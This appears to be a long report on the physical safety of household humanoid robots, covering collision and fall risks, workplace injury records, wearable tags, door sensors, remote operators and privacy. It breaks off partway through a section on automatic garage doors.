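Collisions become a problem again when the robot carries heavy objects, because the load adds to its effective mass. With 25 kg in its arms, the 30 kg robot has an effective mass of 40 kg instead of 15 kg, and the permitted speed for contact with an adult's chest falls from 0.54 to 0.40 metres per second. DGUV advises against relying on force limiting when a robot handles large, angular or heavy workpieces. In a home, that would exclude chairs, full laundry baskets and cast-iron pans.

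DGUV also calls for new force and pressure measurements after a change of program or parts. In a home, the part changes whenever the robot picks up a different object. A manufacturer can test the empty arm once and rely on the result in every home, but it can't test every object an owner might put in the gripper.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Limiting the force and speed of a robot's arms does not stop the robot from falling on someone. Cutting the power, the traditional last resort for a dangerous machine, may make a robot that has to keep balancing to stay upright fall on the person it was supposed to protect. If a robot 1.68 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, more than 50 times the speed limit for contact with a face.

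Agility Robotics changed the emergency stop on Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot, to keep the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Engineers call this a category 1 stop, and Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that the power goes off only after the machine has slowed to a stop.

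This is an improvement, but it still doesn't give the robot a safe state. A controlled stop needs a working battery, motors and balance control, and one of those may be what failed. The robot may also be halfway through a step, or a child may be pulling on its arm.

Engineers also can't just slow the legs to speeds that are safe on contact. The roboticist Rodney Brooks explains in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that when current humanoids become unstable, powerful motors pump energy into their legs to keep them balanced. Normally the legs push against the ground and the energy dissipates within a few hundred milliseconds. If the robot falls instead, its stiff metal legs may swing freely with that energy and hit anyone nearby. Limits strict enough to make the legs harmless could leave them too weak to prevent the fall.

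Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot. He has stood close to smaller humanoids, but warns against taking this as reassurance about larger ones. Doubling a robot's size in every direction multiplies its mass by 2³ = 8, and Brooks concludes that keeping it balanced takes at least eight times as much energy. A robot 50% larger needs about 3.4 times as much. The energy released in a fall grows even faster, by a factor of 16 when the robot's size doubles, because the larger robot is heavier and also falls from higher up.

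Brooks has a commercial interest in the comparison because his company builds wheeled robots, but that doesn't affect the physics. His argument is weaker where it assumes that a larger robot is a scaled-up copy of a smaller one. According to heise online's *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use*, NEO is about as tall as an adult but lighter than the much shorter Unitree G1, which weighs 35 kg. The article lists Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 at 57 kg and Figure 02 at 70 kg. A 70 kg robot of NEO's height could release nearly 580 joules in a fall, compared with about 250 for NEO. A lighter design makes falls much less dangerous, though 250 joules is still a lot for a toddler to absorb.

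Brooks also predicted that regulators wouldn't certify walking humanoids to work among people until someone designed a much safer one. Agility unveiled its attempt, Digit 5, in September 2026. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. The new one uses AI and extra sensors to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down if necessary, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It also signals with lights and sounds before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner.

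Kneeling is a sensible response because a robot close to the ground has less far to fall. But it is a robot-side measure that requires the robot to detect the person early enough to get down, so it can fail if the person appears suddenly or the sensors miss them. Kneeling also takes up floor space, and a toddler could be standing where the knees come down. People may pass a warehouse robot only occasionally, but a robot in a busy kitchen might have to kneel for most of the evening.

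Replacing legs with wheels would remove much of the problem, but wheeled robots have trouble with stairs. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled ones, and Brooks also considers wheels inherently safer. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* ranks stability as the main safety concern for humanoids, and ISO is still drafting a standard for balancing robots.

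### Light and soft robots for the home

1X's NEO is a good example of how far a robot's body can be designed for safety. Its motors drive the joints through tendons, which keeps the moving parts light, and a soft polymer lattice covers the body from head to toe, according to The Robot Report. 1X says the joints yield when pushed and have no gaps that could pinch a finger.

NEO is strong despite its low weight. 1X lists a maximum lift of 70 kg, more than twice the robot's own weight, and a carrying capacity of 25 kg, slightly more than the roughly 23 kg that Agility's industrial robot, Digit 5, can carry. But holding up 70 kg takes nearly 690 newtons, almost five times the clamping limit for an adult's chest. Even holding 8 kg, which NEO can do with one arm, takes about 80 newtons, more than the limit for a face. A robot this strong can squeeze a person safely only if its controller restricts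 the force, and the controller has to relax that restriction for heavy chores.

1X lists a top hand speed of 8 metres per second and a top running speed of 6.2 for NEO, although Merritt describes the robot as slow-moving. At its top running speed, a 30 kg robot has about 577 joules of kinetic energy, more than twice what it could release by falling over. The hand could in principle move at about 60 times the speed limit for contact with an unpadded robot arm at face height. Padding raises that limit, but not to the hand's top speed, so a child's safety depends on speed limits in the controller as well as on the soft body.

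1X also reports a head injury criterion below 250. This measure comes from car crash testing and is based on how sharply the head accelerates. The reported value is less than half the 500 that Paez-Granados and Billard treat as the acceptable limit for children. But the result depends heavily on the speed of impact and on what the robot hits, and it doesn't cover injuries from trapped fingers or from falling to the floor after the impact.

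To make contact safe, a home robot therefore mostly gives up speed, along with the heavy, sharp and hot chores. Lucci and colleagues propose recovering some of the speed by combining force limiting with distance monitoring. The robot moves fast when people are far away and slows as they approach, so that any collision happens at a contact-safe speed. Under their formula, a robot that needs 0.3 seconds to stop could move at about 1 metre per second when a person standing still is 30 centimetres away, instead of 0.06. But the robot would again need to know where people are, and if it failed to detect a child, its arm would hit the child at the higher speed.

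## What do workplace injury records show about fences and shared spaces?

Researchers have studied three sets of US injury records, covering compensation claims, severe injuries and deaths. These records can't show whether fences protect people better than force limits or distance monitoring do, mainly because nobody knows how many robots had fences or how much time people spent near them. They are more useful for finding out how people get hurt despite safeguards. Many of the victims were clearing a jam or making a repair, which someone will also have to do for a robot at home.

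### Compensation claims in Ohio

The largest set of records comes from Ohio's state-run insurer, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched its claims for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless" and found 2,399 candidates. Three reviewers read each incident's description, typically one to three sentences long, and concluded that 1,076 of the claims involved a robot.

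Most of the injuries were minor. About 85% of the claims were "medical-only", meaning the worker missed no more than seven days. One claim was for a death, and six permanent total disabilities accounted for almost half of the $8.3 million total cost.

Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but they couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for some employers. Ending the period in 2020 may also exaggerate the trend, because the pandemic closed many factories that year. Manufacturing claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020.

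The reviewers also noted whether the robot had a cage. It had none in 336 claims and had one in 150, but the descriptions in the other 590 were too vague to tell. If all of those robots had cages, the caged total would be 740. Even with a complete count, we would need to know how many of Ohio's robots had cages to tell whether uncaged robots are more dangerous.

In 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time. Overexertion, such as straining to lift robot parts, caused about a fifth of all claims, and slips, trips and falls caused another tenth. In 165 claims, the worker struck against an object. Stopping the robot sooner would have prevented few of these injuries. Similarly, a parent at home could hurt their back lifting a 30 kg robot that has run out of battery on the stairs, and making the robot lighter would do the most to prevent that.

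### What "collaborative" means in the Ohio figures

Suresh and colleagues report that 75.7% of the claims involved robotic arms for "collaborative applications" in a shared workspace. The figure doesn't show that cobots cause three-quarters of robot injuries.

The reviewers used the label for applications in which a person works with a robot, whether or not the robot limited its force. These included assembly, material handling, inspection and welding. Welders, cutters and solderers were the largest occupational group among the claimants, and a conventional welding robot is strong, fast and dangerous to touch while it is moving. The data begin in 2001, before modern cobots were on the market, and the early years had more claims than the later ones.

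The only other categories were "autonomous/automatic", with 34 claims, and "undetermined", with 227. A robot can usually hurt only someone close to it, so a label for people working with robots will cover most injuries however safe cobots are. The 75.7% figure would be equally possible whether force-limited cobots were much safer than fenced robots or more dangerous.

### Severe injuries

US employers must tell OSHA when a work accident puts someone in hospital or causes an amputation or the loss of an eye. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures to the legs and feet. Amputations are probably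 over-represented, because an employer has to report a lost fingertip but not a broken finger that a clinic treats the same day.

To find the causes, Sanders and colleagues sorted the written descriptions by theme, using some categories chosen in advance and others that emerged from the text. Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, list the main ones:

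- guards and interlocks that were inadequate or easy to bypass
- failure to lock the power off during maintenance
- collision detection that couldn't pick out individual limbs
- inadequate warnings
- workers who lacked training or didn't follow procedures

In several of these cases, the employer had constrained the environment with a guard or a procedure, but it was too weak or somebody bypassed it. A family would probably also bypass a stair gate or a no-go zone that got in the way.

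Protecting limbs depends on the robot's sensors as much as on the room. Of the 66 injuries from stationary robots, 32 were to fingers and hands, and a system designed to detect a whole person may not react when only a hand comes near. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and collision avoidance that can detect individual extremities. A toddler's hand is smaller than a worker's, so it would probably be harder to detect.

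Mobile robots would also cause different injuries in a home. A robot that breaks an adult's leg could hit a toddler in the chest or head.

### Deaths during maintenance

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths found in a national census of fatal work injuries. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of them. In 32 cases, the robot was described as making contact with the person while moving under its own power.

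These totals depend heavily on the search method. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) mentions an earlier search of the same census that found 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne's search covered two more years but found a third fewer deaths. He believes his limited list of keywords may have missed some, and there is no agreed definition of a robot to search for.

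At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance on the robot. The descriptions give the type of maintenance in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those it was unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Ten of the 41 descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or curtain, but the true number of cases involving one may be higher, because many descriptions were too brief to show whether the robot had one or whether the victim was inside it.

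Evidence from other countries also suggests that many victims had a reason to be within the robot's reach. Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which most accidents happened when a robot moved unexpectedly against a worker inside its working area. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, analysed 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation, and 46% during operation, though typically during abnormal work, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. Lee and colleagues attribute 148 of the accidents directly to people entering dangerous places or reaching into dangerous parts, and suspect that haste and tight deadlines were often the reason.

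Fences may still be useful, since we would expect a high share of maintenance deaths if fences prevented most of the others. EHS Daily Advisor, a workplace-safety publication, points out that enclosures keep people away from robots during production, so people are most likely to encounter a robot during setup, testing or repair. The better a fence works, the larger the share of the remaining accidents that happen after someone has gone past it.

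The records give less reason to rely on training. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), from NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, describes the death of a machine operator with fifteen years' experience in die-casting. He had completed a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. He entered the working range of a running robot, presumably to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole.

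### Clearing a jam at home

Household robots will jam too, for example when a sock gets caught in a wrist joint or a plate sticks in the gripper. In a factory, the person who clears the jam should know how to lock the power off first, but in a home, whoever is nearest will clear it. A home also has no interlocked gate to stop the robot when that person approaches.

Working sensors did not prevent a driverless forklift from killing a 45-year-old worker at a water-bottling company in Washington State in 2015. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, reports that the forklift had stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected an obstruction. Investigators believe the worker tried to remove a piece of plastic from the forks without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the path the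 sensors covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted automatically and the forks came down on him.

The manufacturer's instructions said to press the emergency stop before removing an obstruction, and the investigators recommended training, refresher courses and spot checks. None of that is realistic for a grandparent pulling a tea towel out of a robot's hand. A home robot would need to treat a jam differently from a person walking past. When jammed, it could lower its arms before anyone touched it and wait for a manual restart.

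Sensors can also misidentify a person. In South Korea in 2023, a robot identified a man as a box, lifted him with its gripper and crushed him, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. Accidents like this are the most relevant to a robot that relies on its own perception, but the US records contain little about them. Most of the deaths Layne found seem to have involved traditional industrial robots, which repeat programmed movements.

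### Injuries per robot, and per hour near one

Comparing fenced robots with robots in shared spaces requires an injury rate, and the choice of denominator can reverse the result. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

| | Fenced robots | Robots in shared spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robots | 1,000 | 100 |
| Injuries in a year | 4 | 2 |
| Injuries per 1,000 robots | 4 | 20 |
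| Hours a year that someone is within reach of each robot | 20 | 1,000 |
| Injuries per 100,000 hours within reach | 20 | 2 |

The fenced robots look twice as dangerous as the shared ones by number of injuries, and ten times as dangerous per hour that people spend within reach. Per robot, the shared ones look five times as dangerous. The per-robot rate is the fairer test of a fence, because a fence works by reducing the time people spend within reach. The hourly rate is more relevant to a home, where people will be close to the robot anyway. The Ohio claims provide only the number of injuries, and only for fewer than half of the cases.

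*Improvements in Robot Application Safety*, a paper from the cobot manufacturer Universal Robots, gives an accident rate per robot for Germany. David Brandt, the company's technology officer, divided the German accident insurers' count of robot accidents that caused at least three days' absence by an estimate of the number of industrial robots in use. In 2020, the rate was 0.00043 accidents per robot, or about one for every 2,300 robots. It fell by roughly 6–7% a year from 2013 to 2020.

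Brandt also compares the German rate with an estimated 8% annual risk of a forklift accident in the US, and concludes that the forklift risk is 186 times higher. That comparison is weak because the two figures come from different countries and may count different kinds of accident. The German rate is more credible, but it combines fenced robots with cobots, so it can't show which are safer.

If home robots injured people at the German rate per robot, a million of them would cause about 430 such injuries a year. At the German rate per hour of operation, they would cause about 160, assuming a factory robot runs for 4,000 hours a year and a home robot for four hours a day. Neither figure is a forecast, because the German robots mostly worked around trained adults, and many presumably had fences.

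The risk per robot has probably fallen in the US as well. Layne counted seven to nine deaths in each five- or six-year period, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. But he had no count of fenced US robots, so nobody can tell from his figures how much of the improvement came from fencing.

Other research uses the number of workers as the denominator. Researchers at Sapienza University of Rome studied 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries and found that a 10% increase in robots per thousand workers led to a 1.96% decrease in injuries, according to ITIF (2025), a US technology-policy think tank. This is good evidence that robots can make factories safer overall, but it covers injuries of every kind. Robots may reduce that total by taking over dangerous jobs, even if they injure some of the people who still work near them.

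### The lack of records on cobots

None of these sources gives a separate injury rate for force-limited cobots. The Korean figures don't distinguish them from other robots, and the Ohio label is too broad to single them out. Rarity doesn't explain the missing rate, since EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace-safety agency, cites a 2024 survey in which 10% of respondents in industry reported that their workplace used cobots.

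Even a good cobot injury rate would need careful interpretation. According to EU-OSHA, in most current applications people and cobots work side by side on separate tasks or take turns. The rate would mainly cover adults who know what the robot is about to do, and it would reflect the effects of any fences, scanners and floor markings their employers had added.

Experiments offer some evidence about force limiting by itself. Hamrikova and colleagues describe tests by the German Aerospace Center in which a lightweight robot arm struck soft materials, including lamb tissue, with tools such as knives and screwdrivers. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply. When the robot detected the contact and stopped, the forces were much lower and the researchers observed no injuries. The researchers still concluded that robots working with people shouldn't carry sharp-edged tools. Stopping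 quickly on contact may make a knife less dangerous, but a lab test can't show how often a robot would stop in time in a kitchen.

Better records would help. Schoonover and colleagues note that the US has no standard codes for robot injuries, so researchers have to search for keywords. Suresh and colleagues suggest reporting the robot's model number. Home robots could log their working hours and the time that someone was within reach, which would supply the missing exposure data needed to calculate injury rates. They would be less reliable at counting injuries, because a robot that failed to detect a child's hand might not record hitting it.

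## Can a home and its occupants be equipped the way a factory is?

A household can easily copy some factory measures. A family can lock a cupboard, close a door or run the robot while everyone is out. Measures that depend on people wearing or remembering something are harder to copy, because an employer can enforce them and a family mostly can't. Toddlers and guests may not follow them.

### Worn tags

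Many of Amazon's warehouse robots drive on floors that people normally stay off, but workers occasionally have to walk in to repair a machine or pick up a fallen item. Some therefore wear a Robotic Tech Vest, a pair of braces attached to an electronic belt, which signals their presence to the robots. TechCrunch reported that Amazon introduced it at more than 25 sites in about a year. Previously, workers marked the floor cells where they would be working so that the route-planning software could avoid them. With the vest, the robots detect the wearer from farther away and change course without anyone marking cells. According to Engadget's *Amazon made a vest to keep robots from pummeling humans*, this also lets work continue when a quick fix might otherwise shut down the whole operation.

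The vest works alongside the robots' own obstacle detection. Fences typically surround the areas where Amazon's floor-guided robots drive. In Amazon's account of one Californian warehouse, only 25 to 30 people per shift wear the vest, and a wearer activates an "access path" before entering the fenced area. The others don't need a vest because the fence separates them from the robots, but a home's occupants share rooms with the robot. Amazon designed another mobile robot, Proteus, to detect and avoid obstacles by itself, so it doesn't need the fence.

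A home version would probably use radio tags. Slovák, Melicher and colleagues (2021), in *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario*, tested tags that use ultra-wideband radio, which sends very short pulses. A fixed unit on the ceiling, called an anchor, sends the tag a message, and the tag replies after a known delay. The distance between them is

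d = c × (T − D) / 2

where T is the time from sending the message to receiving the reply, D is the tag's delay and c is the speed of light. Distances to several anchors together give a position. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so measuring a distance to within 10 centimetres means timing the round trip to within about two-thirds of a nanosecond.

At the faster radio settings, the measured positions had a spread of 0.14 to 0.21 metres, and the system updated them 35 to 59 times a second. At a slow setting, the spread reached 0.38 metres, and the system made only three updates a second and lost a fifth of the measurements. The tag was on a stationary trolley in these tests. A person would move, and their body would sometimes block the signal, which needs a clear line of sight.

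Even so, the tags are accurate enough to be useful. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers less than 5 centimetres between updates, so the tag's delay and position error would together add about a quarter of a metre to the gap the robot has to keep. A bigger problem is that a tag marks only one point on the body, and a hand can be most of a metre away from a tag on a belt.

The main weakness of tags is that a system relying on them can't detect a person without one. Slovák and colleagues recognised this and used a depth camera to detect people and untagged objects. They put tags on supply trolleys so that a known trolley could pass the robot without slowing it down. They considered tags alone unsatisfactory because an untagged trolley could enter unnoticed. When the camera recognised a person, the system ignored any exempt tag, even one the person was carrying.

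A home robot should follow the same rule. It can take extra care when it detects a tag, but it should never treat the absence of a tag as a reason to be less careful.

### Do people wear safety devices at home?

The closest evidence comes from the alarm pendants that older people wear to call for help after a fall. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90 in and around Cambridge for a year. In 143 falls, the participants were alone and couldn't get up. They had some kind of alarm in 141 of these falls, but didn't use it in 80% of them. In 38 falls, a person who had an alarm lay on the floor for more than an hour, and in 37 of these the person didn't use it.

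The 80% figure doesn't measure how many people would leave a robot tag in a drawer, because it includes people whose call bell was fixed to the wall and people who were wearing a pendant but chose not to press it, for instance because they feared being taken to hospital. A robot tag works without a button, so a wearer's reluctance to press one wouldn't matter.

One participant kept the alarm pendant on the back of a chair because she didn't feel she had to wear it yet. Another had taken it off for bed and spent the night on the floor, unable to reach it on the bedside table. A third pressed the button, but a power cut the day before had disabled the alarm. The anchors that Slovák and colleagues used have no batteries, so a power cut would disable them too.

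People with dementia are even less likely to use such devices reliably. *Access to, use of, and experiences with social alarms* (Puaschitz, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 19 interviews from a Norwegian trial with people living at home. It reports that 46% weren't carrying their alarm during the interview and 54% didn't know they had one. The sample is small, and the percentages fit 13 people better than 19. One couple's alarm hung from a violin on the living-room wall. In another home, a wife wore her husband's alarm so she could call for help if he fell.

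Explaining a device's purpose doesn't always persuade people to use it. *Implementation difficulties and solutions for a smart-clothes assisted home nursing care program* describes a project in which a nurse asked people with dementia or a healing hip to wear a sensor vest day and night. Seven took it off at night. After she patiently explained why they should keep it on, two agreed and five still refused.

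Other evidence suggests that people will wear a device regularly. *New Freedom through Medical Devices* surveyed users of a Swiss emergency wristwatch, and 98% reported wearing it during the day and 93% at night. People who had stopped using the watch may have been less likely to respond, but a watch is also easier to live with than a pendant. *Wearable Use in an Observational Study Among Older Adults* found that participants wore wrist trackers on most days, and cites earlier work that recorded use on up to 98% of study days.

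Support seems to make a large difference. *Accuracy, Usability, and Adherence of Smartwatches for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* mentions an earlier trial in which 43% of the people given a smartwatch never recorded any data. In the newer trial, with intensive training and on-call technical help, everyone wore the watch for at least two days. But only a little over a tenth wore it for more than five hours a day throughout the month.

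So a motivated adult with a comfortable device might wear it nearly all the time. But a robot that relied on tags would need everyone in the house to wear one at the same time. If four people each wear a tag 95% of the time and forget independently, all four are wearing one about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The robot would miss at least one of them nearly a fifth of the time.

The robot could catch some of these lapses. It could refuse to start if a registered tag was silent, or if a tag had been still for hours, which would probably have exposed the one on the violin. But it wouldn't detect that a wife was wearing her husband's tag or that a guest had never been given one.

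Infants are the hardest to equip. They can't agree to wear a tag, they pull things off, and a tag small enough to be comfortable may be small enough to swallow. Sewing tags into clothes would help, except when the infant is undressed for a bath or in hot weather. Guests would need spare tags, and the host would have to remember to hand them out at the door. Pets are probably the easiest to equip, since many already wear a collar.

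### Doors, locks and an empty house

Changes to the rooms don't require anyone to wear anything. Most are cheap, but they also lapse in different ways.

| Measure | Hazard it reduces | Cost or effort | How it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-go zone set in an app | The robot falling downstairs or entering a nursery | Minutes to set up | The robot misjudges its position, or someone deletes the zone |
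| Floor marker or barrier | The same | Cheap, but visible | A rug covers the marker, or someone moves the barrier |
| Locked cupboard | A child or the robot reaching knives or bleach | Cheap; an extra step at each use | Somebody leaves it open |
| Door sensor | A person walking in unnoticed | Cheap; needs power and a link to the robot | The battery dies, or the family switches it off |
| Fixed camera | A person hidden from the robot's own cameras | Installation, calibration and privacy | Sunlight, steam or a new shelf |
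| Closed room | Contact with anyone outside the room | The family can't use the room | Someone opens the door or was already inside |
| Empty home | Nearly all contact with people | Scheduling | Someone comes home early or never left |

The strongest argument for these measures is that they don't depend on the robot's intelligence. A closed door separates a toddler from a robot whether or not the robot can recognise a toddler, and a parent can check the door at a glance, which nobody can do with a neural network. A latch also fails for different reasons from a learned detector, so it may still protect a child when the detector makes a mistake. Many parents of toddlers already use stair gates and cupboard locks, so they would have to change less than a household without children would.

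A no-go zone offers limited protection because it has no physical barrier. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* mentions that owners can bar NEO from specific parts of the home, but the robot can obey only if it knows its own location. The zone also restricts only the robot, so barring NEO from the nursery doesn't stop a toddler from walking out of the nursery into the kitchen.

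A robot can detect physical markers placed in its surroundings, such as the floor stickers used by some of Amazon's warehouse robots and the boundary wires used by many robot mowers. Where there is a drop, a barrier is better than a marker. One robot vacuum manual, Manuals.online's *Safety Information*, forbids using the machine in an area above ground level without a barrier. It also tells owners to pick up cables and remove fragile or small items from the floor. This is manageable for a robot that does one job at floor level, but a robot with arms can reach worktops, shelves and the hob, so the owner would have much more to clear away before each chore.

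A door sensor is probably the best value on the list, because it makes a kitchen door work like the interlocked gate of a factory cell. If the door is 3 metres from the dishwasher, a child running at 2.5 metres per second takes 1.2 seconds to get there. The robot in the earlier example needs half a second to stop its arm, so it would have a little time to lower a knife. The robot could also be programmed not to start until the door was shut.

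As in a factory, the main danger is that someone is still in the room when the robot starts. An adult could reduce this danger by checking the room, leaving last and starting the robot from outside. But many kitchens have no door, and families may not use a sensor they think they don't need. In the smart-vest project, most family carers left the front-door alarm off because they believed the person they cared for wouldn't go out alone.

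Fixed cameras can cover a kitchen that has no door, but they need more space and upkeep than a simple switch. Slovák and colleagues mounted their depth camera 2.5 metres above the floor and compared each image with a reference image of the empty room. Their robot arm could reach only 0.54 metres, but even at the camera's lowest resolution, the danger zone needed a radius of 3.2 metres. At a higher resolution, the radius grew to 5.5 metres because the images took longer to process. A person walks the extra 2.3 metres in 1.4 seconds. Faster processing would avoid much of that increase, but in most kitchens even a 3-metre zone means the robot stops whenever anyone is in the room.

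The camera also had trouble recognising a person directly beneath it, and changes in sunlight disturbed the comparison with the reference image. To remove noise, the software ignored changes in position of less than 0.3 metres. That threshold worked for adults and trolleys, but it could have filtered out a baby lying on the floor. The system had no safety certification.

Running the robot in an empty house removes more risk than any other measure here, because the robot can't hit, trap or fall on anyone. 1X suggests this on the product page for its robot, *NEO*, where it invites owners to list their chores, schedule a time and come back to a cleaner home. The robot can still start a fire or flood the kitchen, and nobody will be there to smell smoke. It can also leave a hazard for later, such as a knife at the edge of the worktop.

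Some homes are also rarely empty. A frail person who seldom goes out may have the most to gain from a household robot, but would have to share the house with it. Closing off one room at a time would be more practical for them, as long as they could manage without that room and remembered not to go in.

### Homes designed for robots

A new home could include some of these measures from the start, such as a kitchen door with a built-in sensor, a high locking drawer for knives and a hob that a parent can switch off at the wall. Wide aisles and level floors would help a robot keep its distance from people and stay balanced, and would also suit people who use wheelchairs.

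Standards for such features are at an early stage. ISO's robotics committee has a working group on infrastructure for robot applications, separate from its group on the safety of service robots, which suggests that engineers see the robot's surroundings as something to standardise. The infrastructure group's title covers any kind of site, though, and dwellings are harder to standardise than warehouses. The NESS's *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025) points out that homes are chaotic and optimised for people. Most robots sold in the next few years will also have to work in existing houses, where moving a wall costs far more than fitting a stair gate and may cost more than the robot.

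### What makers forbid

A manufacturer can also make a home safer by limiting what the robot may do there. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said NEO can't pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp, Road to VR reported at the robot's launch in 2025. This rules out many of the chores in which limiting the robot's force would do little to protect people.

These limits are easier to enforce for some objects than for others. A robot can estimate an object's weight from the load on its joints, and a heat sensor can detect a hot pan. Sharpness is harder to measure without touching the blade, so the robot has to recognise a knife by sight, perhaps when only the handle is sticking out of the cutlery basket, and it may pick the knife up if it fails. In practice, a ban on sharp objects therefore depends on the robot's abilities rather than on changes to the home, unless someone removes the knives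 first.

Makers of simpler robots restrict the people around them as well. Under the vacuum manual in ManualsLib's *Safety Information*, children may use the machine from the age of 8 with supervision, and owners must keep children and pets at a safe distance while it is running. Almost anyone would accept that for a small vacuum cleaner. For a humanoid that unloads the dishwasher, the same rule would require an adult to watch either the child or the robot, which would take up much of the time the robot was supposed to save.

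### Remote human operators

Owners can schedule a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset to guide NEO remotely through chores it hasn't learned. 1X describes the robot as autonomous by default, but Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that NEO would reach American homes at the end of the year and that operators would control it at first.

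A human operator helps most with semantic safety, because almost any adult knows not to put a plastic tub on a hot hob or keep unloading knives next to a toddler. But the operator has to rely on the robot's body and cameras. When Joanna Stern tested NEO for The Wall Street Journal, the robot nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher under human control, according to Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). Road to VR suggests that operators probably work from visual cues alone, with some delay, and compares this to pouring a glass of wine with numb hands.

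A remote operator may react too slowly when a child comes close. If the video and commands take 0.2 seconds to travel and the operator takes 0.7 seconds to react, a toddler moving at 1 metre per second covers 0.9 metres before the arm begins to brake, so the robot would still need an automatic stop. Operators are also present only for scheduled sessions, and providing one for every robot all day would require a very large workforce.

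### What cameras and tags reveal

These measures collect different amounts of information about the household. A door sensor records only whether the door is open. A tag that reports its position 35 times a second produces about 3 million positions a day, enough to show who was in which bedroom and for how long. A camera also records what people look like and what they are doing.

Preventing a collision requires very little of this information. A fixed camera could process its images inside the house, signal the robot to stop and delete the images immediately. But a remote operator needs to see the room, and 1X also wants data from homes to improve the robot. Børnich told The Wall Street Journal that NEO could potentially blur people, but that it becomes more useful the more data its owner shares, and that anyone buying it in 2026 accepts this "social contract". Buyers can accept it for themselves,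 but visiting friends and cleaners haven't agreed to it, and toddlers are too young to agree.

Fleming and Brayne raise a similar concern about video cameras in American care homes, where safety has to be weighed against privacy and dignity. A resident who could lie on the floor for hours after a fall may benefit enough from a camera to justify it. A camera is hard to justify in a kitchen with a door, because a sensor on the door gives much of the same protection against a child walking in and reveals almost nothing about the occupants. The case for a camera is better in an open-plan kitchen, if the images stay in the house.

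### The dishwasher with a door sensor

Suppose the family with the toddler closes the kitchen door while the robot works and washes sharp knives by hand so that none go into the dishwasher. The following invented numbers illustrate how much these measures could achieve and where they could fail.

The robot unloads the dishwasher once a day. Without precautions, the toddler wanders in during one session in ten, or about 36 times a year. If the parents remember to close the door 95% of the time, that falls to about 1.8 times a year. If they also keep knives out of nine loads in ten, the child walks in on a robot unloading knives about once every five and a half years.

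That is a 200-fold reduction for almost no money, but only if the two lapses are independent, and they probably aren't. On a day when a parent is ill or relatives are staying, someone may leave the door open and also put the knives in the dishwasher. If the knives were in the dishwasher every time the door was open, the rate would go back up to 1.8 a year.

A sensor that kept the robot from starting while the door was open would protect against a forgotten door, whatever else was happening that day. The toddler could then reach a moving robot only by opening the door, which would stop the robot, or by already being in the kitchen when it started. The parents could still tape the sensor down if they got tired of the robot stopping.

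Neither the door nor the sensor stops the robot from putting the plastic tub on the hot hob, and with the door closed, the family may take longer to notice the smoke. Switching the hob off at the wall before the robot starts would keep it from heating up later, but it would still be hot for a while after cooking. The parents would have to wait for it to cool, or the robot would have to recognise that it was hot.

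## What harm have robots done in homes and public places so far?

Among automatic machines in the home, garage doors have the best-documented record of injuring people. Injuries from robot lawnmowers are much less well documented, and few homes have general-purpose robots yet. Humanoid robots injured several people in 2026, mostly at public performances.

### Garage doors

An automatic garage door moves a heavy panel through a space where children play, often unsupervised. Between 1982 and late 1992, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission received reports of 54 children aged 2 to 14 who died under these doors, according to its *Safety Commission Publishes Final Rules For Automatic Garage Door Openers* (1992). Typically, a child had got hold of the controls and the closing door failed to reverse.

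Politicians acted after two children died in separate accidents around Minneapolis on the same day in 1988, as Wadsworth (2007) recounts in *New Federal Law Targets Garage Door Openers*. The resulting federal law introduced two layers of protection:

- Openers made from January 1991 had to reverse the door when it hit something.
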